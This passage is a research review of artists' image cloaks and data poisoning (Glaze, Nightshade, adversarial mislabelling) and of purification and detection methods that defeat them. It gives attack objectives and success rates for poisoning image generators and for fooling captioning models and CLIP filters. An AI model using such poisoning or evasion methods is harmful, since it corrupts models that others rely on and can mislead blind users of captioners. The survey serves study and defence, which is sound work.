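A filter that catches 47% of 300 images leaves 159, which is still enough for the attack. Comparing pictures with captions caught 89% of plainly mislabelled poison, but it does badly here because the comparison programs use different features from a generator's encoder. Their features mainly capture what a picture shows, whereas the encoder has to preserve the detail needed to rebuild it. A 10% false-alarm rate would also remove 60 million clean pictures from a dataset of 600 million.

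The company could instead look for concepts that suddenly become more common, but normal variation in the data can hide the poison. When the team drew pairs of random 500,000-picture samples from LAION, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples. Adding 300 poison images changed the frequency of most concepts by less than 30%.

These results show that off-the-shelf filters miss most of the poison. Shan and colleagues expected that a company could catch more of it with a specially adapted comparison model. Later researchers built LightShed, a detector trained on Nightshade's own output, which is a harder test for Nightshade than off-the-shelf filters.

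The remaining defence is to replace every caption with one written by a captioning program. The team tried this with BLIP, a public captioner, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6%. BLIP still captioned a perturbed image of a dog as a dog, which is the caption the attack needs.

### Making the captioner write a false caption

Companies now routinely replace captions to improve quality rather than for security. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues surveyed 13 image generators in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (2025). The makers of three disclosed nothing useful about their captions. Of the other ten, the two oldest used captions from the web, and the eight released since OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in 2023 all used captions written by vision-language models. Six of those eight used a captioner that anyone can download.

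Plain mislabelling fails when a company rewrites the captions, because the captioner replaces the false label with a correct one. Wu and colleagues, who again include Shan, therefore perturb the picture so that the captioner produces the false label, an attack they call adversarial mislabelling. The table compares the attacks in a case where the company rewrites all captions and the attacker wants the prompt "cat" to produce statues.

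| Attack | What a person sees | New caption | Features in the generator's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | Statue | "Statue" | Statue |
| Nightshade | Cat | "Cat" | Statue |
| Adversarial mislabelling | Statue | "Cat" | Statue |

Plain mislabelling fails once the pictures are recaptioned, because the new captions match them. Nightshade survives recaptioning, but it has to be made for the generator's encoder. Wu and colleagues write that clean-label poison made for one generator is likely to have little effect on others, which is hard to reconcile with the transfer rates of 72% to 90% in the Nightshade paper. Adversarial mislabelling avoids this dependence on the encoder because it only has to mislead the captioner. The generator then receives a picture that does show a statue, with the wrong caption, so the poison should work on any design of generator.

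The perturbation is an ordinary evasion attack on the captioner's image encoder φ. Given a picture of a statue x and a picture of a cat x_t, the program minimises

distance( φ(x + δ), φ(x_t) )

with no pixel changing by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255. That is a fairly generous budget, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10.

The attack made three public captioners (LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM) write the intended false caption 71% to 73% of the time on one large picture collection and 89% to 93% of the time on another. The second collection's photographs are more detailed, which probably leaves more room to hide a perturbation. Asking the captioner for longer or more careful descriptions made almost no difference.

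The team then fine-tuned generators on the results. With 125 successfully mislabelled pictures for each of 25 concepts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the wrong thing 95% of the time, SDXL 94% and FLUX, a newer transformer-based model, 99%. A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 did so 9% of the time. The 3,125 poison images made up a quarter of the fine-tuning set, which is a very high share, but smaller amounts also worked. The failure rate was 58% with 25 images per concept and 82% with 50. When a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model was trained from scratch with 2.5% of its data poisoned, it failed 97% of the time.

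These figures apply when the attacker has access to the captioner. Perturbations made for one captioner fooled others less than 1% of the time. When Wu and colleagues computed perturbations on eight public image encoders at once, the success rate rose to 73% on LLaVA and 81% on BLIP-3, but only to 19% on CogVLM, whose encoder differs more from the eight.

The same method made Microsoft's commercial captioner write the false caption for 42% of pictures, and Google's for 45%. The paper's headline success rate of over 73% comes from a later stage, in which the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the pictures that had fooled each service. The resulting models drew the wrong thing 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. Selecting pictures this way is realistic, because anyone can submit a picture to these services for a fraction of a cent and post only those that work.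 But the test covered only four pairs of concepts, which the team chose because the attack worked best on them. After the team reported the flaw, Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

Captioners are still vulnerable. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) changed 7 of the 577 patches into which a captioning model divides a picture, and got a caption of the attacker's choice 94% to 96% of the time. The same changes work on any picture. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack on the image encoder that made a model call a military tank an ambulance, though the attacker had full access to the encoder.

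### Which defences worked against false captions

A company can process each picture before captioning it and still train the generator on the original, so the processing doesn't lower the quality of the training images. Saving the picture as a JPEG, a common compressed format, reduced the rate of false captions to zero. Blurring reduced it to 11% and adding noise to 26%. Checking pictures against their captions with CLIP removed all the poison and only 5% of clean pictures. A picture of a statue with a caption about a cat is visibly mismatched, unlike a Nightshade image.

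Wu and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack against both defences, which minimises

distance( φ(JPEG(x + δ)), φ(x_t) ) − α · sim(x + δ, c_t)

Here JPEG is a smooth approximation of the compression, c_t is the caption of the cat picture, and sim is the CLIP score that the filter uses. The rate of false captions after compression rose from zero to 89%, and the filter now caught only 6% of the poison.

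This attacker knew the company's exact defence, but a real artist has to post images before seeing it, as Fawkes users did. The attack computed on eight encoders weakens this objection. Wu and colleagues did not design it against any defence, yet it still produced false captions 77% of the time after JPEG compression, and the CLIP filter caught only 13% of its images.

A company could also use several captioners. Choosing at random among the captions from three of them cut the rate of false captions to 38%, but the generator still drew the wrong thing 60% of the time. Always choosing the caption with the best CLIP score gave a false caption 99% of the time, because the adaptive attack raises the false caption's score.

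The strongest defence was DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and most of the perturbation. It reduced the adaptive attack's rate of false captions to 1.7%. But it also blurred detail in clean pictures, and their captions became so much worse that a normal quality filter would have discarded over a quarter of the dataset. Processing 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one Titan RTX. At that speed, a thousand such cards would need about ten months to process 600 million pictures.

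## Whether protective changes can be removed

A cloak protects a picture only until someone removes it. Purification removes the perturbation while keeping what a person sees in the picture. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had argued that Fawkes users were bound to lose to such countermeasures because they have to act first. Hönig, Rando and colleagues made the same second-mover argument about art in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024).

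1. Once somebody has downloaded a picture, the artist cannot change the cloak on that copy.
2. The mimic chooses a method afterwards and can try several.
3. The cloak therefore has to withstand every method anyone might use on it, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
4. No small perturbation can be relied on to do that.

Artists can replace the pictures on their own websites, and the Glaze Project expects its users to cloak their work again after each update. Replacing a picture does not change the copies that other people already have, and web archives may keep the old version. A mimic who needs only 20 works can use these older copies.

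The mimic chooses a method after the artist does, and can also check the result. A cloak is meant to be nearly invisible, so the protected picture still shows the artist's style. The mimic can compare the picture with the generator's output and change methods until the styles match, but the artist gets no such feedback.

Removing a cloak may not require removing the artist's brushwork with it. If people can still see the style in a cloaked picture, the information needed to imitate it is still there, and a model that processed pictures more as people do could learn it. If every removal method did destroy the brushwork, a cloak could still work in practice, because the resulting pictures would be useless to a mimic. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the style existing methods preserve.

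### The dispute over IMPRESS

In 2023 Bochuan Cao and colleagues published IMPRESS, the first purification method designed specifically for art cloaks. They had noticed that a generator's encoder and decoder return a clean picture almost unchanged but alter a cloaked one more, because its latent no longer matches its pixels. IMPRESS looks for a nearby picture without this discrepancy:

minimise ‖x′ − D(h(x′))‖² over all x′ with LPIPS(x′, x̃) < p

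Here x̃ is the cloaked picture, x′ the purified one, h the encoder and D the decoder. The limit p keeps x′ looking like x̃.

Shan, Wu and colleagues ran the IMPRESS code and published their objections in December 2023 in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. They pointed out that the original tests had used Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the generator had already learned, so a good imitation of Monet is little evidence that IMPRESS removed the cloak. When they tried IMPRESS on works by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, the imitations had many visible flaws. IMPRESS also did badly on smoothly painted works by two historical artists, and it blurred pictures that had never been cloaked.

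The Glaze group also objected to the scoring. Cao's team had used CLIP to check whether an imitation belonged to the right genre, but CLIP will classify even a very bad cubist painting as cubist. The same objection applies to the automatic scores in the original Glaze paper, which the group had stopped using by then. The group's reply also has a weakness, since its evidence consists of sample pictures for four artists, with no panel of judges.

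### A test with human judges

Hönig and colleagues supplied the judges. They tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated imitations for ten prompts. They then did the same with unprotected versions of the pictures. Five people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared each pair of imitations. One study asked which picture had the higher quality, and another asked which was closer to the artist's style. For each artist and question,

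success rate = votes for the imitation made from protected art / (10 prompts × 5 judges)

A cloak that works perfectly gives a rate near 0%. A rate of 50% means that the protection made no difference.

The team compared ordinary fine-tuning with four ways of getting round the cloak. The simplest adds random noise to the pictures before training. Another is DiffPure, the strongest of the defences against false captions. Noisy upscaling also adds noise, then enlarges the pictures with a program that was trained on noisy pictures and so removes the noise, along with much of the cloak. IMPRESS++ extends IMPRESS and needs access to the model's internals. The table gives the average success rate for style, then for quality.

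| Method | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.8%, 22.2% | 19.4%, 9.0% | 21.8%, 11.6% |
| Added noise | 35.4%, 29.6% | 35.4%, 21.0% | 31.2%, 20.6% |
| IMPRESS++ | 27.8%, 35.4% | 31.6%, 37.4% | 28.6%, 32.2% |
| DiffPure | 37.6%, 32.0% | 37.4%, 35.8% | 31.0%, 26.6% |
| Noisy upscaling | 41.6%, 39.4% | 44.2%, 42.8% | 44.0%, 45.0% |
| Best of the four for each prompt | 51.2%, 56.6% | 53.4%, 62.0% | 52.4%, 56.6% |

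Across the two questions combined, noisy upscaling had a median success rate above 40% for every tool. It worked about as well for the contemporary artists (43.5%) as for the historical ones (42.2%), which answers Shan's main objection to IMPRESS. Glaze's designers had tested a similar method that compressed the picture before enlarging it. That method failed because the enlarging program magnified the marks left by compression, but it worked once the compression was replaced with noise.

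Hönig and colleagues add that their most successful methods used only techniques that existed before the protections came out. If so, a mimic did not have to wait for a future method, and the second-mover argument does not need to rely on one.

The cloaks still had some effect, because no single method reached an average of 50%. In the last row of the table, 50% would not mean complete success for the mimic, because the team used the judges' own votes to choose the best method for each prompt. If all four methods had matched the unprotected imitation exactly and every vote were an independent coin toss, this selection would have given about 72%. A real mimic can also try four methods and keep the best picture, but so can someone who starts from unprotected art.

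Results varied widely between artists. For Glaze with noisy upscaling, the success rate for style ranged from 30% to 58%. The artist with the lowest rate had a style that the model imitated badly even from unprotected work. When all five judges preferred the imitation made from unprotected work, the one made from purified pictures was often still clean, and neither had captured the style.

### Why the two evaluations of Glaze disagree

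Even when nobody tried to remove the cloak, Glaze did much worse in the new study than in its own evaluation. In the original surveys, artists called about 6% of imitations from cloaked work successful and about 4% of those from uncloaked work unsuccessful. A judge comparing the two should prefer the imitation from cloaked work only if it succeeded or the other one failed, which should happen at most 10% of the time. In the new study, the imitations from cloaked work received 30.8% of the votes on style.

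The training set-up explains at least part of the gap. Hönig and colleagues used a standard public fine-tuning script, not adapted to defeat Glaze. The script that the Glaze team shared with them produced noticeably worse imitations, even from unprotected art. One reason may be that it used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper reported version 2.1. A cloak looks more effective when the imitator is weak, as DALL·E-mega was in the original evaluation. Artists cannot control which script a mimic uses.

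The judges also differed, as Glaze's were mostly artists, who notice faults that other people miss. Hönig and colleagues approached artists too, but most were reluctant to join a study that might expose the limits of protective tools. The researchers argue that ordinary people's opinions are relevant because they buy art. Both results could then be right, since a client might accept an imitation that an artist would reject.

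Finally, Glaze's participants rated how well the protection worked, while Hönig's chose between two pictures. Careless answers in a forced choice push the result towards 50%. If one vote in five were random, a true rate of 10% would appear as 18%. Hönig's team screened out low-quality responses, so careless answers probably account for only a small part of the difference.

### Glaze 2.1

Hönig and colleagues shared their results with the tools' makers before publishing. The Glaze Project tested noisy upscaling and confirmed that it had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. It replied that the method also damages the image. The added noise destroys many pixels and the upscaler fills the gaps with estimates, so a mimic who removes more of the cloak also loses more of the style. The Glaze Project says this loss is worst for faces, textured work and strong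 contrasts. Styles with flat colours and smooth surfaces lose less and are therefore the most exposed, particularly cartoons and anime that the base model can already imitate.

The Glaze Project first tested its own version of the attack, then added results from Hönig's code and acknowledged that the code produced better pictures. In response, it released Glaze 2.1 with sample images to show the improvement, but no new survey of artists.

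Hönig and colleagues had also tested Glaze 2.0 and the second version of Mist on one contemporary artist's work. Both changed the pictures more visibly than the earlier versions did, and noisy upscaling still worked. But the artist draws in a cartoon style, where the Glaze Project expects its tool to be weakest, so the test provides little evidence about oil paintings. They write that Glaze 2.1 protects against the specific attacks they described, but that it cannot help pictures already online and that someone could adapt to it. By September 2024, *GLEAN* had described such an adaptation, a removal model trained on the output of Glaze 2.1, with promising results.

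### Learning a tool's pattern

The Glaze Project keeps its code private to make adaptive attacks harder. It also says the cloak is different on each artwork, which should make it hard to reverse-engineer. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) did not need the code, because anyone can run the finished program on their own pictures and compare the results with the originals.

LightShed learns from such pairs. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed version. An ordinary autoencoder reproduces the whole picture, but this one learns to discard the subject and output only the perturbation. For a new picture, LightShed measures the entropy of that output, which is a measure of how varied its values are. High entropy means that the network has found a cloak, while a clean picture should give an almost blank result. To clean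 a picture, LightShed subtracts the estimated perturbation:

x_clean = x̃ − δ̂

LightShed flagged 99.98% of Nightshade images and no clean ones. The best filters in the Nightshade paper had caught less than half of the poison. A single LightShed model can also recognise the output of several tools.

Each cloak is different, but cloaks from one tool evidently have enough in common for a network to learn. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) examined these shared features in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*. The changes made by Glaze and Nightshade follow the content of the picture and strengthen its already dominant spatial patterns, rather than being scattered like random noise. Applying both tools to the same picture made the protection easier to detect.

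Shan and colleagues argued that Nightshade would be useful even if companies could detect it, because a company that discards the poisoned pictures is not training on them. That argument holds only if the company discards the pictures, and LightShed lets it clean them instead.

The University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, reported in 2025 that people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times. The LightShed researchers say they want to prompt better tools and warn artists of the risk. They share LightShed's code only on request and for research.

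### Ordinary image editors

LightShed has to learn from examples of each kind of protection. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested whether a mimic needs such a specialised tool. They gave protected pictures to general-purpose image-editing models with a short instruction to remove noise, and did not adapt the method to any particular protection.

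Their eight case studies cover six kinds of protection, and only one, Mist, is a cloak for art. UnGANable is meant to stop programs from manipulating photographs of faces. SIREN adds a hidden mark that reappears in the output of a model trained on the picture, so the owner can prove the picture was used. The other three are watermarks, which show where a picture came from. The team did not test Glaze or Nightshade. The table gives results for the editing model the researchers favoured in each case.

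| Protection | What the test measured | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Faces that a manipulation program could reproduce | 0% | 77.8% |
| SIREN | Generated pictures traced to marked training data | 100% | 1.6% |
| PRC watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 25.8% |
| Tree-Ring watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68.1% |
| VINE watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 87.8% |
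| Mist | Imitations with the right style among CLIP's top three guesses | 1.3% | 74.6% |

The method worked very well against some protections and only moderately against others. VINE's mark resisted removal because it consists of broad, gradual variations across the picture, while editing models mostly redraw fine detail. But much of the mark lay near the edges, and trimming 0.7% of the picture cut the detection rate to 6.6%. Newer and larger editing models were generally better at removing protections, so the protections are likely to get weaker as these models improve.

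Four of the cases compared the editors with specialised removal methods. One such method, INSIGHT, relies on people's ability to see through a cloak. It photographs the protected picture to record what a person sees, then adjusts the picture to match the photograph. On the measure in the table, INSIGHT reached 48.2% against Mist, while the editor reached 74.6%.

The evidence on Mist is the most relevant to artists but also the weakest. The team used 19 Van Gogh paintings and scored the imitations with CLIP, repeating both faults that Shan's group had found in the IMPRESS tests. CLIP ranked Van Gogh's style first for only 4.1% of the imitations.

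Pleimling and colleagues also had people compare generated pictures, in this case of cats, though only 15 took part. In more than 80% of comparisons, participants found the cats more convincing when the training pictures had been protected and then run through OpenAI's GPT-4o than when they had never been protected. GPT-4o was therefore changing the pictures in ways that went beyond removing the protection. Those changes help someone who wants a realistic cat, but they could erase what is distinctive about an artist's work, which the study did not measure. When LightShed was used instead, participants preferred pictures from unprotected training data over 85% of the time, so it had not fully removed Mist's cloak.

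The team then tried to build protections that would survive cleaning. They put an editing model inside the programs that compute UnGANable's and SIREN's perturbations, so that each round of the search accounted for the cleaning. Of 17 faces protected this way, only 17% withstood the editor, and SIREN's detection rate still fell from 99% to zero. In both cases the search soon stopped making progress, possibly because of a fault in how the team set it up, so the results do not prove that a resistant cloak is impossible.

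### When the mimic uses a different model

When an attack on a classifier fails to transfer, it has no effect. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* that the consequences are worse for a cloak. A generator redraws any picture it edits, so if the cloak does not affect that generator, the new copy comes out without the cloak. The mimic can then use the copy with any model, including the one the cloak was meant to disrupt.

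Six protections were tested on 2,100 editing tasks, with all perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The purifier, EditorClean, is based on FLUX, which has a different architecture, and was trained without protected pictures. The table shows the FID between edits of protected pictures and edits of the clean originals. A lower FID means weaker protection.

| Protection | No purification | Compression | IMPRESS | EditorClean |
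|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | 71.8 | 47.2 | 94.2 | 29.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 69.9 | 47.4 | 82.3 | 33.9 |
| AdvDM | 60.4 | 49.8 | 69.2 | 24.5 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53.5 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 19.9 |

Even unprotected pictures score about 14 after compression, so EditorClean removed most of the effect. IMPRESS usually made the results worse, which supports Shan's complaint that it damages pictures.

Switching to another model does not always defeat the protection. When the team edited the protected pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 without purifying them, the figure for Mist fell only from 71.8 to 68.0. The cloak transferred well between two versions of the same model design but poorly to a different design. These tasks involved editing pictures of celebrities, objects and animals, so they do not directly show how well a mimic could learn a painter's style.

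In *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) returned to the idea behind IMPRESS. They found that cloaks from different tools generally work by breaking the match between a picture and its latent. Their method restores the match by first suppressing fine-grained noise in the latent and then recovering the picture's broader structure. It needs access to the generator's internals but no knowledge of the protection, and it outperformed DiffPure and IMPRESS.

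A developer may be able to use a more robust image encoder instead of purifying images. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes an encoder trained to give stable latents when its input changes slightly. When the researchers fine-tuned a generator with this encoder, Nightshade's success rate stayed low even as they increased the share of poison. The encoder also weakened Glaze, Mist and PhotoGuard in tests of image editing, and it takes no more time to run than an ordinary encoder.

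### Cloaks that have resisted removal

A few recent cloaks have survived their designers' own tests. *BlurGuard* (2025) aims to make protection against image editing harder to purify, and *DIA* (2025) reports that its protection withstood most of the purification methods tried. In *VOID*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the largest claim, having first examined why 24 earlier protections fail.

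They found that the latent of a protected picture stays much closer to the original's than to the false target. Part of the reason is that the encoder computes an average and a spread for each number in the latent, then draws a random value from that range. Earlier cloaks try to shift the averages. Qiu and colleagues measured the largest effect a change to the picture could have in each of five encoders. The mean limit was 0.78 times the size of the change for the averages and 6.5 times for the spreads.

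Qiu and colleagues also blame the noise that a diffusion model adds to a latent. If the cloak has changed the latent by d, the noisy latent is

zₜ = aₜ (z₀ + d) + bₜ ε

and d shrinks with aₜ as the noise increases. But the picture's own latent z₀ shrinks by the same factor, so the noise does not favour one over the other. The cloak probably disappears first because d is so much smaller to begin with.

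VOID therefore enlarges the encoder's spreads so much that the random draw destroys the picture's structure. It also counteracts the mechanism that steers generation towards the prompt. In tests with ten kinds of mimicry, VOID raised the average FID of the imitations to 365, compared with 113 for the best earlier protection; a higher FID is better for the artist. Qiu and colleagues report that VOID also withstands purification and attacks by someone who knows how it works.

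That makes VOID the strongest candidate so far, but its designers ran these tests themselves. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had all come with adaptive tests too. It will be important to test VOID on generators with a different architecture, given how well EditorClean worked against cloaks computed on Stable Diffusion.

### Whether protection has to be perfect

The Glaze Project disagrees with Hönig and colleagues mainly about what the tools' imperfections mean for artists. Hönig and colleagues warn that an insecure tool may persuade artists to publish work they would otherwise have held back. The Glaze Project takes them to be making the broader claim that imperfect protection is worse than none, and replies that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are all imperfect and all worth having.

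Cloaks are only partly comparable to spam filters. When a filter fails, its makers update it, and the messages that got through usually do little lasting harm. A cloak is more like encryption on a file that an opponent has already copied, because breaking the method exposes everything it ever protected. People still encrypt such files if the secret will lose its value before anyone can read it. Similarly, a few years' delay could be very useful to an artist whose style keeps changing. But Glaze did not delay mimics who knew about noisy upscaling.

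An imperfect cloak can still stop mimics who don't try to remove it. None of these studies measured how many mimics try to remove cloaks, but removal takes less effort now that an ordinary image editor can often do it. Zhao and colleagues add that someone might remove a cloak accidentally by running a picture through an editing service.

Removal also takes far longer for a company cleaning a training dataset than for a mimic cleaning a few works. EditorClean takes about a minute per picture on one graphics card, so a mimic could clean 20 works in about 20 minutes, but a dataset of 600 million pictures would take the same card more than 1,100 years. Slow removal therefore helps Nightshade, which is aimed at companies, more than Glaze. But a company could use a fast detector to find the protected pictures and clean only those, or adopt a robust encoder that makes cleaning unnecessary.

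Artists would be less likely to be misled if they could check their protection before posting. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) present PATINA, a tool for doing this. They applied six protection methods at nine strengths to 300 artworks and found that the same setting protected some works much better than others. Works that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. PATINA makes one short trial cloak, predicts how well each setting would protect the work, and recommends the weakest one that should be enough.

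A work counted as protected if about half of its imitations lost the style or were too distorted to use. By one measure of style, using the same setting for every work left 17.8% of all works unprotected, and 48.4% of the hardest quarter. PATINA reduced these figures to 3.8% and 3.0% with changes that were equally visible on average. The tests did not include Glaze.

The figures assume that the mimic does not purify the pictures. Kang and colleagues found that, under strong purification, many of the works were not protected at any setting. For these works, PATINA can only warn the artist before the picture goes online that a cloak is unlikely to protect it.

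## Whether poisoning by artists deters scraping, and whether it is legitimate

Existing methods can often remove a cloak, which lets a mimic or a company copy the artist's work anyway. A cloak could still be useful if it made taking pictures without consent more expensive. Whether it deters anyone depends on how the cost of removing it compares with the cost of asking permission. MediaNama (2024) quotes the Nightshade team as saying that they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data, not to break models.

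The idea of using data as leverage predates Nightshade. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a proposal from Northwestern University researchers for the public to bargain with companies using its data, since the companies' algorithms are useless without it. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), Zhao suggested milder measures to artists at an online meeting in 2022, including tracking how much of an artist's work a model had used so that the artist could claim a share of the profit. The artist Karla Ortiz asked instead for a tool that would return bananas to anyone who put Ortiz's name in a prompt.

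### The deterrence argument

In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues start from the weakness of opt-outs and argue as follows.

1. Opt-outs are voluntary. A company can ignore them, and the owner can seldom prove that it did.
2. Poisoning needs nobody's cooperation, and a fairly small number of images can damage a concept.
3. A company that has trained on poison has no cheap repair and may have to go back to an older model.
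4. Searching for poison costs money for every picture in the dataset, including the clean ones.
5. If the company finds a suspect picture and discards it, the artist gets what an opt-out was supposed to provide.
6. Ignoring consent therefore costs more than it used to, and licensed pictures become more attractive.

HubSpot's *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon* also predicts that developers will avoid poisoned pictures because cleaning them would cost more, so the poison would act as a "do not scrape" flag.

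The claim about cost is weaker than it sounds, because the cost depends on the detector's speed. Training the first Stable Diffusion cost about $4 per processor-hour. At that rate, a detector that takes one second per picture would cost about $670,000 to run on 600 million pictures, more than the training did. But a detector that checks 100 pictures a second would cost under $7,000, and dataset builders already run programs over every picture to compare it with its caption. Cleaning is slower, at about a minute per picture for EditorClean, but the company only has to clean the pictures it has flagged. If 1% of the pictures had cloaks, cleaning them would cost about $400,000, and discarding them would cost almost nothing.

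Even the slow detector adds only about a tenth of a cent per picture, so its cost would push a company to switch to licensed pictures only if they were already almost as cheap as scraped ones. Shan and colleagues can reply that each new version of the poison would require another detector, and that the company still risks missing some poison. That risk could matter more than the cost of screening, but nobody outside the companies knows how they assess it. AI Business' *The Insidious Way Artists Can Thwart AI Training on Their Art* calls the added cost the pivotal question and quotes a security researcher who compares the contest to the "whack-a-mole" fight against film piracy.

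### How far crawlers obey opt-outs

The usual opt-out is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists unwanted crawlers and the pages they should avoid. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), including Shan and Zhao, tested whether AI crawlers obey it. They set up one site that disallowed all crawlers in robots.txt and another that disallowed AI crawlers by name, and logged the visits for six months from September 2024.

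Nine AI crawlers visited the sites unprompted. Seven complied with robots.txt, including those that gather training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but did not comply. ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching the file, although it complied when the team later asked ChatGPT to open the sites.

The crawlers behind third-party apps in ChatGPT's store did much worse. Of the 23, one read and obeyed the file, and 20 never requested it. These crawlers fetch pages to answer users' questions, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how crawlers that collect training data behave. The logs also can't be used to detect an AI crawler that identifies itself as an ordinary browser.

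Other studies are less favourable to the crawlers. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites a finding that scrapers comply less as the instructions get stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely check the file. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites a finding that compliance was moderate and that some violations came from bots using another crawler's name.

So companies can ignore opt-outs, but most of the large ones respected them in the direct test. A bigger problem is that few artists manage to opt out. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of the artists who had just learned about it, 75% said they would probably use it. The team also examined 1,182 artists' websites, over 78% of which used one of eight hosting services. Only one of those services, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt, and none of its customers in the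 sample had done so. Squarespace offered a single button for turning away AI crawlers, and 17% of its artists had used it.

Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, found the same pattern among 3.4 million websites in five European countries. The share of sites that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. On hosting and shop platforms that made the opt-out their default, 60% to 95% of sites had one, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on. Platform defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs, so platforms, rather than the people who made the pictures, chose most of those opt-outs.

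Opting out can also remove a site from Google's search results, because Google uses one crawler for both search and AI. Instead of blocking the crawler, the site can add a line asking Google not to train on its content, but outsiders cannot check whether Google complies. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, says small sites must either allow AI training or become harder to find.

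A robots.txt opt-out covers only the site it is on, so it doesn't apply to a drawing that a fan reposts elsewhere, whereas a cloak remains in the file. Opt-outs also come too late for pictures that developers have already downloaded. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined 11.6 million items from the 50 largest source domains in part of a web-scraped set of captioned pictures. By its count, about 47% came from sites that completely blocked OpenAI's training crawler.

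### Use, and effects on commercial models

Glaze had 1.6 million downloads before Nightshade's public release, according to an AFP report carried by TRT World, and more than 5 million by March 2025. Nightshade passed 250,000 downloads in its first five days and 2 million by March 2025.

Download counts can overstate the number of users, because one artist may download several versions. Liu and colleagues' survey gives a better idea of use. Of the 203 artists, 169 had done something in response to AI art, and 71% of those used Glaze, or about 59% of the whole sample. The share is probably lower among artists in general, since the team recruited through professional networks and included Glaze's makers.

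There is no documented case of Nightshade damaging a commercial model. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of an article from August 2026, says nobody can prove a broad effect and most large AI companies say little about poisoning. OpenAI has acknowledged that its crawlers encounter poisoning attempts, but that does not mean any worked. Large AI companies also clean their data before training and seldom disclose what is in it, so an outsider who saw a generator draw dogs badly could not trace the fault to poison.

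Nightshade has been downloaded enough times that it could in principle affect some concepts. If each of the 2 million downloads put one poisoned picture into a dataset of 600 million, and users divided their attacks evenly among 1,000 concepts, each concept would get 2,000 poisoned pictures. By the 2% rule from the Nightshade experiments, that is enough for "alien", which needs about 1,400, but far too few for a concept that needs 24,000. The estimate also assumes that nobody filters the data and that everyone who attacks a concept pushes it towards the same wrong subject.

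There is also no good evidence that poisoning has led companies to seek consent. AI companies have paid some large publishers for licences. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular websites stopped barring OpenAI's training crawler, and Liu and colleagues found that many of them belonged to publishers with licensing deals. Those publishers had large archives to sell, whereas an individual illustrator has much less to bargain with and would probably need to act with many others. Zhao told AFP that several companies had asked to use Nightshade. A studio with a large catalogue could poison a concept more consistently than scattered individuals can.

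### The critics' case

In the Polish essay *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (October 2026) repeats the warning by Hönig and colleagues that cloaks give artists a false sense of security. Wilkowski adds that each artist has to know about the tools and apply them alone, and that developers can adapt. Wilkowski would count an attack as real resistance only if it made AI useless for some important purpose. That is a fair objection to calling Glaze a political movement, but an artist may only want to make one style harder to copy.

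The tools may give artists false security, but the survey suggests that artists can want a protection without trusting it. Among those who had not heard of robots.txt, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. Even so, 47% of all the artists surveyed were interested in using it or already did. Besides using Glaze, many posted less work or smaller copies. These results don't show how many artists overestimate Glaze, which is presented as stronger protection than robots.txt, a request that crawlers can ignore.

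Cheap filtering also means that some artists may accept a visible cloak on their work and get little for it.

Poisoning can also harm people who never scraped any art. If Nightshade corrupts "dog" in an image generator, everyone who uses that generator gets worse pictures of dogs, including people who would have been happy to pay the artists. A university group that trains on a public dataset may suffer more than a large company, because it has less money for filtering. The attack on captioning programs could also mislead blind people, who use such programs to find out what a picture shows, for example by making the program write "cat" for a statue. Karen Hao asks in a 2021 article, reprinted in Hao (2023), whether poisoning might simply make more work for content moderators and the people who label data.

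### Altering one's own work, and sabotage

Zhao has compared Nightshade to putting hot sauce in one's own lunch because somebody keeps stealing it. Unlike an ordinary saboteur, the artist does not break into anything, and a company that leaves the picture alone is not harmed.

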